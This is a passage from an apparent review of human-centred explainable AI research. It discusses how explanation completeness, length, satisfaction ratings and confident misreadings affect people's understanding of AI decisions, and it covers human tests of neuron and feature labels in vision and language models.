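All three explanations have perfect erasure comprehensiveness, including the one that never mentions debt. The model refuses only when both conditions hold, so removing either one reverses the decision. If the model instead refused anyone who met *either* condition, an explanation that named only income would have an erasure comprehensiveness of 0.00, because the debt would still cause a refusal, but its sufficiency would be perfect. Erasure comprehensiveness therefore depends on how the causes combine as well as how many the explanation names, and researchers should report it together with sufficiency.

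Korman and Khemlani's theory predicts that the job-loss explanation will seem more complete than the one that lists income and debt separately. The extra link in the job-loss explanation describes the applicant's life and adds nothing about the model. An applicant satisfied with that explanation might spend months looking for better-paid work when paying off £3,000 of card debt would have been enough.

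## Do more comprehensive explanations make an AI easier to understand?

An explanation that omits a cause can leave people worse at predicting an AI than no explanation would. In the earlier example of the two-part loan rule, 400 of the bank's 1,000 applicants have low incomes, but the model refuses only the 100 who also have too much card debt. The table shows how well three readers would predict all 1,000 decisions.

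| What the reader knows | What the reader predicts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Most people get a loan | An offer every time | 900 |
| The model refuses people with low incomes | 400 refusals | 700 |
| Both conditions | 100 refusals | 1,000 |

Knowing only about income is worse than knowing none of the model's reasons, because the reader mistakes half of the rule for the whole rule.

Cases like this suggest that intuitive understanding depends on comprehensiveness. However, every added reason also gives people more to read, remember and combine.

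### What people learned about a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues tested the claim in 2013 with a program that recommended songs. It worked in two stages:

1. It compared five artists the participant had named with the listening records of about 200,000 users of the music website Last.fm. It found the 15 most similar listeners and picked 20 artists they often played.
2. It took the 25 most popular songs by each of those artists. For each song, 100 decision trees voted on whether the participant would like it, based on features such as loudness, tempo and key. The program recommended the eight songs with the most votes.

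Seventeen people aged 19 to 34 took part, none with a background in computer science. They listened to the songs, read explanations on paper and told a researcher after each song why they thought the program had chosen it. Everyone received a full list of the features the program could use. The rest of the explanation depended on which of four groups they were in.

| Group | Explanation of each song | Similar listeners shown | Program's certainty | Flow chart of the whole process |
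|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One tree trained to imitate the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | One tree with a single feature, trained to imitate the 100 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The researchers varied soundness by changing the explanation of each song, and completeness by changing everything else. To score people's mental models, they counted correct statements about the program, subtracted incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. For example, a person gained credit for realising that the program combined several features and lost credit for naming a feature it did not use. The statements came from remarks during the session and answers to a questionnaire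 at the end.

Kulesza and colleagues found that the group whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness had three of the four highest scores, including the top score of 8.4. They had expected the medium explanations to work best and the fullest ones to overload people. The group with low soundness and high completeness had the second-highest average. The two groups with less complete explanations did worst, even though one of them saw the trees the program actually used. The researchers therefore concluded that completeness matters more than soundness.

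People in the two high-completeness groups also named more features that the program used (5.5 on average, compared with 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer that it did not use (4.6 compared with 6.3). They found the explanations more worth the effort. However, people whose explanations were complete but unsound trusted them least. One of them could not see why the program kept returning to loudness.

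Some additions helped more than others. Half of the people who referred to the flow chart then described the program's process correctly, a larger share than for any other part of the explanation. Only two people mentioned the certainty score, once each.

The study is weak evidence for a general rule, since each group had only four or five people. The more complete explanations were also longer, so we can't tell whether people benefited from the coverage or from spending more time on the material. The scoring may also have favoured completeness, because people with the flow chart could gain credit by describing what it showed, while the others had to work out the process themselves. Nobody had to predict which songs the program would choose.

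The evidence for ranking completeness above soundness is even weaker. A tree with a single feature leaves out the other features that influenced the choice of song. By making the explanation less sound, the researchers also made it less complete, so the study doesn't cleanly compare the two qualities.

Participants did not always treat a complete explanation as complete. Although they all had the full list of features, every participant assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the program used lyrics.

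### Do people prefer more causes or fewer?

People often rate everyday explanations more highly when they include more causes. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes an experiment by Zemla and colleagues (2017) that used questions such as why China's population was not falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. One answer was that ethnic minorities and rural people were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could afford the fine. A third answer combined the two.

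Ninety people each rated one answer to each of six such questions. The joined answers got higher average ratings than the separate ones for all six questions, and 75 of the 90 people showed this preference. Zemla and colleagues found a similar pattern in 24 explanations from Reddit. Explanations with more separate causes tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.64), but so did longer ones (0.60).

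The joined answers contained all the words of both separate answers, so this experiment also couldn't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of length. It measured approval, not understanding, and people approved of joined answers without checking them. For example, one suggested cause of China's growing population was a falling death rate, but the death rate had risen slightly. People could likewise approve more of an AI explanation if it added causes that the model never used.

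Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. They tested this idea, which they call complexity matching, in four experiments:

- In the first, 286 people read about events such as a university's good year, with either one detail or three. They expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex when there were three details (5.59 out of 9, compared with 4.95).
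- In the second, 201 people wrote their own explanations. They wrote about 31 words for events with three details and 26 for events with one, but gave almost the same number of causes (1.29 and 1.26).
- In the third, 523 people rated some of these explanations. For each extra point of complexity, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points for events with three details and 0.24 points for events with one.
- In the fourth, every event had two details. The 253 participants expected a more complex explanation when one detail was good and the other bad (5.67) than when both were good or both were bad (5.15).

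These results suggest that an applicant with a good salary and a mixed credit record will expect a fuller explanation than one with no income. They don't show that the fuller explanation should cover more causes. The explanations in the third experiment mostly gave one or two causes, however complex they seemed, and the complex ones described those causes in more depth. The fourth experiment held the length of the event description constant, but not the length of the explanation.

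*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) found an apparently opposite preference, for explanations with fewer causes. In one experiment, students read about an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one symptom each. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% of the students chose the single disease over the pair. Later experiments showed that people needed disproportionately strong evidence to favour the explanation with two causes. People who chose a simple but unlikely explanation also tended to overestimate how common its cause was.

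This doesn't contradict the claim about comprehensiveness, because the single disease that students preferred accounted for both symptoms. The students also had to work out which causes were real, whereas an AI's reasons are already settled. If a model refused somebody because of income and card debt, an explanation that mentions only income is incomplete rather than simpler. People who like single causes may still find it more satisfying and not look for the missing reason.

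The preference for simplicity also depends on how causes and effects are related. *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*, a commentary from the Psychonomic Society, discusses a suggestion by Zemla and colleagues that people can reasonably prefer one cause if each cause guarantees the effect, because a second makes the effect no more likely. If each cause only makes the effect more likely, they suggest, adding causes shows more fully why it happened. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared simple and complex explanations. They preferred simple ones most strongly when one cause could explain two independent effects, and less strongly when there was only one effect. In another causal structure, they preferred complex explanations.

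That research defines simplicity as having few *unexplained* causes. By this count, "you lost your job, which lowered your income, which led to the refusal" and "your low income led to the refusal" each have one unexplained cause. A designer can therefore lengthen an explanation without making it seem more complicated.

### Ranking complete explanations of AI decisions

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, brought the question of preference back to AI. They gave 698 people one of six imaginary situations, including a refused loan, a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation. Each person ranked six explanations of the AI's decision. Two of the six covered all the causes:

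- a plain list of every cause
- a comparison with a similar person who got the same result, again covering every cause

The other four gave only the causes that made the difference:

- a counterfactual
- a comparison with somebody who got the opposite result
- a comparison with the person's own past
- a shorter comparison with somebody who got the same result

Over all six situations, people ranked the plain list as the most detailed, understandable, trustworthy and useful explanation, and preferred it overall. They also thought it helped them most to understand the decision, but they found the important information harder to pick out than in most of the other explanations.

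Coverage can't be the only reason the list did well, because the comparison that covered every cause ranked second to last for trustworthiness and usefulness. Some people disliked being compared with others at all. The list may also have done well because a full list includes whichever cause a reader already believes in. About a fifth of participants justified their rankings by naming particular features, such as income or employment in the loan case.

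The loan refusal was an exception to the overall ranking. People in this situation liked the full list less than people in the other situations did, and their favorite explanations were the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant. Both point to something the applicant could change. An applicant may accept seeing fewer of the model's reasons in order to know what to do next.

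Ahn and Alikhani did not test whether people had understood the decisions. They also told participants that the AI was reliable and accurate. Each participant saw all six explanations, so someone who had just read the full list could notice what the shorter ones left out. A real applicant who received only one explanation could not make that comparison.

### What extra length costs

Two related studies measured more directly how much harder longer explanations are to understand. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) told people that an AI had learned which foods or medicines suited various aliens. The explanation was a list of rules, for example that a certain alien should have dairy or vegetables when it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. People checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. *An Evaluation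 of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) also asked people to make a recommendation from the rules and to decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter the answer.

Both teams wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one thing at a time. They lengthened the list from 2 lines to 10, put more options on each line, repeated conditions or introduced new concepts. For instance, one line might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and a later line would use "windy". The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. The two figures in each cell are for food and medicine.

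| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 and 3.3 | 1.0 and 1.2 |
| One more option per line | 1.3 and 1.7 | 1.6 and 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 and 4.6 | 5.9 and 6.0 |
| Defining concepts on separate lines instead of spelling them out where needed | 15.3 and 11.8 | 7.9 and 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 and 2.1 | 0.9 and 1.9 |

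New concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did. Most surprisingly, people were faster when a long condition appeared in full than when it had its own name and definition. A name makes each rule shorter, but the reader has to go back to another line to find out what the name means. The effect of repeating a condition was small, and in Lage and colleagues' study it could have been due to chance.

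People also liked longer lists less. In Narayanan and colleagues' study, people rated a 10-line list about 1.4 points lower than a 2-line list on a 10-point scale. In Lage and colleagues' study, people rated the 10-line list about 0.4 points harder to use on a 5-point scale.

Accuracy changed much less. Lage and colleagues found no clear effect of any of these changes on accuracy, and Narayanan and colleagues found only a slight fall as lists got longer. One reason is that the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed, so harder explanations slowed them down instead of causing mistakes. Another is that both teams excluded people who failed the practice questions. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, and the excluded people may be the ones a long explanation would have confused.

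Neither study tested comprehensiveness. The correct answer always followed from the rules on the page, so even the short lists included everything people needed. A 10-line list described a more complicated imaginary AI than a 2-line list did, rather than describing the same AI more fully.

### When seeing the whole model helps

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing coverage, because some people saw all of a model's weights and others saw none. The model estimated the prices of New York apartments. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Both versions gave the same rounded prices for almost all the apartments, so they differed mainly in presentation.

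In the first experiment, 1,250 people were each given one of four versions of the model or no model. People with a model practised on 10 apartments, where they saw its estimates and the real prices. They then predicted the model's estimates for 12 more. All of them could see the same eight facts about each apartment.

People who saw both weights of the two-feature model predicted its estimates best. People who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. The results were the same when another 750 people did the task with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the United States.

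The people with hidden weights had seen 10 examples of the model's estimates, which probably gave them a rough sense of what it would estimate. Those with eight visible weights may have made mistakes trying to multiply and add them all. The study doesn't show which steps people took, but this would fit Bin Rawshan and colleagues' finding that people skip small terms when they work with weights.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting one of the model's mistakes. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it by adding $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see this figure stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost removed the difference, which suggests the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

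### Separating coverage from length

Most of these findings don't conflict, because the researchers changed different things and measured different outcomes.

| Study | Did coverage of the causes change? | Did the amount to read or combine change? | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Describing how the AI works |
| Zemla and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Ratings |
| Lombrozo | No | Yes | Choice of explanation |
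| Ahn and Alikhani | Yes | Yes | Rankings |
| Narayanan and colleagues, Lage and colleagues | No | Yes | Time, accuracy and ratings |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, weights shown or hidden | Yes | Yes | Predicting the AI |

None of these studies separates comprehensiveness from length, because whenever coverage changed, so did the amount people had to read or combine. In their study of wavy lines, Baer and colleagues avoided changing the length by moving a heat map sideways without resizing it. But moving it off the relevant area also made it cover more of the irrelevant area, so soundness fell along with coverage.

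A cleaner experiment would compare three explanations of the loan refusal:

- **Short, one cause:** "You earn less than £45,000."
- **Long, one cause:** "You earn less than £45,000. The model took this figure from the income box on page two of your form."
- **Long, both causes:** "You earn less than £45,000 and owe more than £5,000. The model refuses people only when both things are true."

The researchers would then ask people what the model decides about someone who earns £30,000 and owes £2,000. The two long versions have 20 words each, so any difference between their results would come from what the words cover. Comparing the two one-cause versions would show the effect of length. The design would still be imperfect, because a second condition may be harder to take in than a remark about a form. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with more causes to find out when adding them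 stops helping.

How long people spend with an explanation probably matters too. In Lage and colleagues' study, every question was about a new alien, so learning one alien's rules didn't help with the next. Kulesza and colleagues' participants spent up to two hours with the same recommender and could go back to earlier explanations. A long explanation may be worth the time for a loan officer who uses the model every day, but not for an applicant who reads one letter. Practice doesn't always solve the problem, though, since people who saw eight weights still did worst after practicing on 10 apartments.

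The evidence only partly supports the claim that more comprehensive explanations make an AI easier to understand. Leaving out a cause that often changes the AI's decision can mislead people, and including it should help if they can still use the explanation as a whole. Adding further causes may raise people's ratings of the explanation without improving their understanding.

A cause adds more to an explanation when it changes more decisions. Suppose the loan model also refuses anyone who gives a false address, which affects 5 of the 1,000 applicants. A reader who doesn't know this rule will make 5 wrong predictions, compared with 300 for a reader who doesn't know about card debt. An explanation for applicants could reasonably leave out the address rule. An auditor would need a different way to decide what to leave out, because a model that used ethnicity in only 5 decisions would still be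 discriminating against 5 people.

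## Do speed and a feeling of understanding show real understanding?

An explanation is intuitively understandable only if people grasp it correctly, quickly and easily. Researchers measure speed by timing people or limiting how long they can look at it, and they measure ease mostly with questionnaires.

| Measure | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Seconds taken to answer a question about the explanation | How long people need | Whether a fast answer came from understanding or a guess |
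| Time pressure | Show the explanation for a tenth of a second, then ask about it | What people take in at a glance | What they would work out with more time |
| Workload scale | "How mentally demanding was the task?" | How hard people felt they worked | Whether the work led to a right answer |
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | "This explanation is sufficiently detailed" (an adapted item) | Whether people feel the explanation meets their needs | Whether they read it correctly |
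| System Causability Scale | "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality" | Whether people feel they know why the AI gave its output | Whether they do know |

Response times are easiest to interpret when accuracy hardly varies, as when longer lists of rules slowed people down without causing many more mistakes. Workload scales are also ambiguous, since someone may report little effort either because an explanation was clear or because they barely read it. The best-known scale, the NASA Task Load Index, asks people to rate a task's mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they did.

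People will also rate explanations they never received. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave the System Causability Scale to 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who had played blackjack with an AI that suggested moves. Some saw only the suggestions, while others also saw what the AI had detected in the cards, such as the total of the player's hand.

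The scale has ten statements, each rated from 1 to 5, and researchers divide the total by 50, so someone who is neutral about every statement scores 0.60. Among people who used the more accurate of two AI models, those who saw what the AI had detected gave an average score of 0.78, and those who saw only its suggestions gave 0.74. The averages differ by two points out of 50, although the first group chose the right move 91% of the time and the second group 85%. Furby and colleagues suggest the scores were close because each person rated only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

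### Sketches shown for a fraction of a second

Zhang and colleagues designed SketchXplain's line drawings to be simple, coherent and quick to interpret, and they are among the few researchers to have tested an explanation for speed. For a photograph of a face, the system works in four steps:

1. A neural network detects facial movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow or a dropped jaw, and uses them to predict one of six expressions.
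2. Grad-CAM makes a heat map for each movement, showing which parts of the photo mattered for detecting it.
3. Another network traces the fine lines in the photo, including wrinkles, and the system fades the lines outside the important areas.
4. The system places 24 curved strokes along the remaining lines and adjusts them 1,000 times, which takes about ten seconds.

Each adjustment tries to make this number smaller:

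loss = −(similarity to the photo) − 0.1 × (similarity to the predicted label) + 0.01 × (curvature of the strokes)

The similarities come from CLIP, an AI model that compares images with text. The second term pulls the drawing towards whatever expression the network predicted. A sketch can therefore look clearly happy without showing what led the network to predict "happy". The researchers accept that their method produces a plausible rationalisation, not an account of the network's inner workings.

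In a test of SketchXplain's drawings, 176 people each saw 72 images for between 33 and 167 milliseconds, with random lines flashed before and after. They then chose the expression from a list of six and picked up to three facial movements. The images were SketchXplain drawings, original photos, heat maps, photos with only the important areas visible, simple outlines of the facial features, or drawings by CLIPasso, an earlier program that ignores the network's concepts.

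At 33 milliseconds, people matched the AI's label more often with SketchXplain or the outline than with the photo. With more time, the photo did best. SketchXplain did better than CLIPasso, and heat maps did worst and did not improve with time. Except in the shortest displays, people also recognised more of the relevant facial movements from SketchXplain than from any other explanation.

This is good evidence that people can read the sketches at a glance, but weaker evidence that the sketches help people understand the AI. Participants had to name the expression in the picture, not predict what the AI would do with another face. Even the outline, which traces the eyes and mouth without using any information about how the network chose its label, conveyed that label within 33 milliseconds. The researchers did not measure whether people could spot the AI's errors.

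Speed also depends on what people already know. In a second study, ten people without clinical training used sketches to judge whether skin lesions were cancerous. The researchers did not run a timed test because participants would first have needed substantial training in warning signs such as a ragged border. Participants generally found SketchXplain's lines informative, but one said they were more complex than a plain outline and took time to understand.

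### Explanations that satisfy without informing

A placebic explanation sounds like an explanation but adds no information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used such explanations to test whether satisfaction ratings can distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. In the study, 189 people chose the best age, from 62 to 70, for imaginary Americans to start claiming their Social Security pensions. They practised on ten cases, seeing the right answer after each one, then did ten test cases without help, for bonus pay.

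During practice, a third of the participants received no explanations. Another third received placebic explanations, for example that claiming at 70 gives this person the most money in the long run. The rest received "actionable" explanations, for example that this person will live a long time and so should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

| Explanations during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
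|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People who had received actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test, measured in years, than people who had received placebic ones. Their errors were also smaller than those of people who had received no explanations, but that difference was not quite significant. They earned significantly larger bonuses than either of the other groups. People who had received placebic explanations did no better than people who had received none.

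Yet people were about equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were placebic or actionable, with any difference smaller than half a point on a seven-point scale. This rating averaged three items, two of which were about whether people had enjoyed the AI or working with it. Other items were more specifically about whether the explanations had helped, for instance by giving "helpful insight to solve future scenarios". On these, the researchers could not establish whether the two groups differed or were equivalent.

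The placebic explanations did not make people significantly more satisfied with the practice session than no explanations did, though Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to.

Some ratings were related to performance. People who thought the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did people who thought the explanations had helped (−0.32). But participants filled in the questionnaire after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus for every answer, so they may have rated the practice highly because the test had gone well. Collecting the ratings before the test would avoid this problem.

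### Easy explanations and what people read into them

An informative, easy-to-read explanation can also leave people with false beliefs about things it doesn't cover. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by asking about what an explanation leaves out as well as what it states.

Their 200 participants saw explanations of a model that judged whether somebody had a high risk of disease. The model was either a small decision tree or a weighted sum, so the researchers could be sure that the explanations were faithful. Each participant saw four types:

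- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a chart of how one person's prediction would change if two of their measurements changed (a decision surface)
- a counterfactual in words
- the whole model, as a tree or an equation with a table of weights

For each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to decide only one of them. The bar chart, for example, could show that glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher insulin level would raise or lower the predicted risk, because the bars gave importance without direction.

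The table shows how often people were right. Xuan and colleagues published three of the figures in the last column only as a chart, so the ones marked "about" are estimates calculated from their regression results.

| Explanation | Rated as | Right about what it states | Recognised what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | Easier | 85% | About 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | Easier | 68% | About 20% |
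| Counterfactual | Harder | 53% | 39% |
| Whole model | Harder | 50% | About 27% |

People better understood the explanations they found easier, so the ease ratings reflected how well they understood the stated content. But the ratings didn't show that most people were inferring too much from these explanations. Random guessing between three answers would score 33%, which is higher than people scored for three of the four types. This may be partly because people are generally reluctant to choose "cannot infer". On average, they chose it for 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four.

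The researchers conclude that easily understood explanations are more misleading. Their evidence comes mainly from the counterfactual, which people found hard and were least likely to read too much into. People also found the whole model hard, but they did not recognise its limits significantly more often than those of the two easy explanations. The study compared only four explanations, each with its own statements, and some statements may have been more tempting than others.

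When an explanation showed whether a statement was true or false, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. When it didn't give enough information to tell, people who recognised this were *less* confident than those who gave a wrong answer, and the difference was significant for the bar chart and the whole model. Confidence was therefore a misleading sign of understanding for these statements. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, except that here people overestimated how much the explanation had told them.

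Response times would not have shown the problem either. People spent between 2.9 and 3.2 minutes on each type of explanation. They spent the least time on the counterfactual, which they rated as hard to understand and misread almost half the time.

### Telling people what an explanation can't show

One possible remedy is to add a second explanation that covers what people tend to invent. In their 2025 proposal for complementary explanations, Xuan and colleagues set out four criteria for choosing a pair. The second explanation should add something new, may give a broader or more detailed view, should avoid repeating the first and should share enough context for people to connect the two. They express the benefit as:

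information gain = information in the second explanation − information it shares with the first

A feature attribution might show that cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol is the only way to change the prediction. A counterfactual could correct this by showing that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would be enough to change it. But the counterfactual alone might lead the patient to think that blood pressure and exercise mattered most. The formula is more a guide than a calculation, because there is no agreed unit for how much intelligible information an explanation contains. The researchers had not yet tested any pairs of explanations on people.

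Later interviews suggest that a second explanation is often not enough. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people without machine learning training three explanations of a credit card decision. One was a set of curves showing how the applicant's score would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. All nine used the curves to judge which features had contributed most to the current score, for example by picking the steepest curve. But the curves show only the effects of changing a feature, so they don't reveal how much its present value contributed.

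When the interviewees then saw all three explanations side by side, including a feature attribution that did answer the question, many kept their first interpretation. One thought the attribution agreed with the curves and took that as proof of having read the curves correctly. A chatbot that answered questions with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told people what was wrong with their original reasoning.

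The researchers therefore built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer a person's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and gives one that can.

The study had 316 participants, who saw either feature attributions or curves. Some had no chatbot, some had a version that only explained the limits, and some had the full Navigator. Participants with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Then, without a chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. Four could be answered from the explanation, and for the other six the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people got those six right.

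| Help before the test | Feature attributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Choosing "cannot tell" every time would have raised people's accuracy on these six questions but lowered it on the other four. For feature attributions, accuracy on those four rose from 67.6% without a chatbot to 80.4% with the Navigator, so people had learned to tell the two kinds of question apart.

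The sizes of the gains are less certain. People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people without one, so some of their improvement may have come from the extra time. But the two chatbot groups took about the same time, so extra time probably doesn't explain why the full Navigator worked better than the chatbot that only explained the limits. The Navigator also had a list of common misreadings from the interviews, and the test covered many of them. For two of the three groups, the published overall scores for feature attributions are four or five points higher than the separate scores imply.

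The Navigator more than doubled people's ability to recognise the explanations' limits, but it did not significantly change their ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand. People who had only learned about the limits of feature attributions rated them as less detailed than people without a chatbot did. A researcher who looked only at the detail rating would have concluded that the chatbot had made things worse.

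### Clear explanations of wrong answers

An explanation can also seem clear when the AI's answer is wrong. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right (73% of the time) but lowered it when the AI was wrong.

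Research by Cohen, Feng and Bloch suggests that asking people how they feel about an explanation won't reveal such harm. They found that trust, confidence and perceived clarity were poor predictors of how well people and an AI performed together.

Fluent explanations can also help. On verbal logic problems, explanations written by a language model led to the highest accuracy and the best recovery from errors, ahead of expert explanations and probability-based support. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends strongly on the type of task. A high clarity rating therefore can't show whether a fluent explanation is helping or harming.

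### Which rating to pair with which test

The most useful way to catch false understanding is to include test questions that the explanation can't settle and have people rate their confidence in each answer. Suppose a loan applicant reads only this counterfactual: "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan." The table shows one possible set of answers.

| Question | Right answer | Applicant's answer | Confidence |
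|---|---|---|---|
| Would you have got the loan with an income of £45,000 and the same debt? | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Did your income count against you more than your card debt? | Cannot tell | Yes | 85% |
| Does the bank refuse everyone who earns less than £45,000? | Cannot tell | Yes | 80% |

If the test had only the first question, the applicant would get full marks, and would probably report being satisfied on a questionnaire. The other two questions show that the applicant confidently holds two false beliefs. Researchers should report how many wrong answers people were sure of, because average confidence combines justified and unjustified certainty. They also need enough questions with definite answers to identify anyone who answers "cannot tell" every time.

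This pairing tests how people read the explanation, so it can't reveal that the explanation is unfaithful. It also doesn't show whether people notice the AI's mistakes. To test that, researchers can show people a mix of correct and incorrect answers from the AI and ask whether each one is right and how sure they are.

Satisfaction and ease ratings are still worth collecting because people may ignore an explanation they dislike. These ratings are easier to interpret if a comparison group receives placebic explanations, which look like explanations but give no real information. If that group is just as satisfied, people may be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

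Time limits can help researchers find the cause of a confident mistake. They could ask the same questions after people have seen the explanation briefly and again after people have studied it for as long as they want. Mistakes that disappear were probably hasty first impressions, which a clearer layout might prevent. If people have plenty of time and still believe that the bank refuses everyone who earns less than £45,000, the explanation probably needs to mention card debt.

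## Can people understand explanations of language models and their internal workings?

A feature attribution or a counterfactual explains a single decision. Some newer explanations describe one small part of a network across many inputs, and in others, a language model explains its own answers. Researchers can test both newer kinds by asking people to make predictions, as they do in simulation tests for simpler models.

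### Which image will activate the unit?

A neural network contains many units, and each one produces a number, called its activation, for every input. One unit in an image classifier might have a high activation for stripes and another for dogs' ears. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers collect photographs or generate artificial images that activate it most.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can learn a unit's behaviour from example images. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that barely activated it, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

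In the main experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing artificial images. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without examples, their accuracy was close to chance. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. The format therefore seems to need little training, although participants learned after each choice whether they had been right.

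In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same kind of test on 767 units from nine image classifiers. People were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs. Newer and larger classifiers were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the older network that Borowski and colleagues had used.

These scores come from the easiest version of the test, in which the two new photographs were among the most and least activating in the collection. For two of the classifiers, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs. Accuracy fell sharply, and with artificial examples it was close to chance. People had learned what activated a unit most, but knew much less about how it usually behaved.

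### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

A short text label is quicker to read than a page of images. But labels have the same weakness as the images, because a language model often writes them from the passages that activate a unit most strongly.

Suppose a unit in a language model activates on 100 passages. The 20 strongest are about missed loan payments, and the other 80 are about late trains, overdue homework and other delays. Five more passages about missed payments don't activate it at all. The label "missed loan payments" is easy to understand and fits all 20 of the strongest examples, but two scores reveal its limits:

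- **Precision** is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the unit: 20/25 = 0.80.
- **Recall** is the share of passages activating the unit that fit the label: 20/100 = 0.20.

Precision here measures the label's soundness, and recall measures its comprehensiveness. A person who knew only this label would wrongly expect the unit not to respond to late trains.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues calculated precision and recall for labels that GPT-4 had written for units in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They sampled 300 labels from the 0.6% that scored highest on an automatic check. Even these averaged only 0.64 for precision and 0.50 for recall. One unit labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also activated in a sentence about the Declaration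 of Independence that didn't mention a day.

The automatic check missed such errors because it used only ten passages per unit, the five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a unit that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the five random passages have only about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

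A label can also correctly describe when a unit activates without showing that the model uses the unit in the way the label implies. To test this, the researchers gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a unit's activation with its value from a different prompt. If the model used that unit to represent the year, its answer should have changed to match the year in the other prompt. They found little or no evidence that the units had the effects their labels implied.

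### Human tests of features since 2025

One unit often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now study *features*, which are patterns of activity across many units. They usually find features by training a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Features don't remove the problem with labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) criticises the AI company Anthropic for claiming that many features match human concepts while acknowledging a sharp distinction between the two.

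Some recent studies have asked people whether features or their descriptions make sense. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students without specialist knowledge looked at images representing each feature and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two specialists rated how plausible they found descriptions of 40 features. For 37 of the features, they agreed on whether the description was good enough. Both methods could miss the problem with a label like "missed loan payments", which is sensible but too narrow.

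*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead asked people to make predictions. Participants studied five photographs marked with a feature's activations and named the concept they thought the feature represented. They then predicted whether its activation would be low, medium or high in each of 16 parts of a photograph. Half of the ten photographs in this task were random, so people also had to recognise when the feature would be inactive. The test was slow, taking an average of 25 minutes for two features, bare branches and water.

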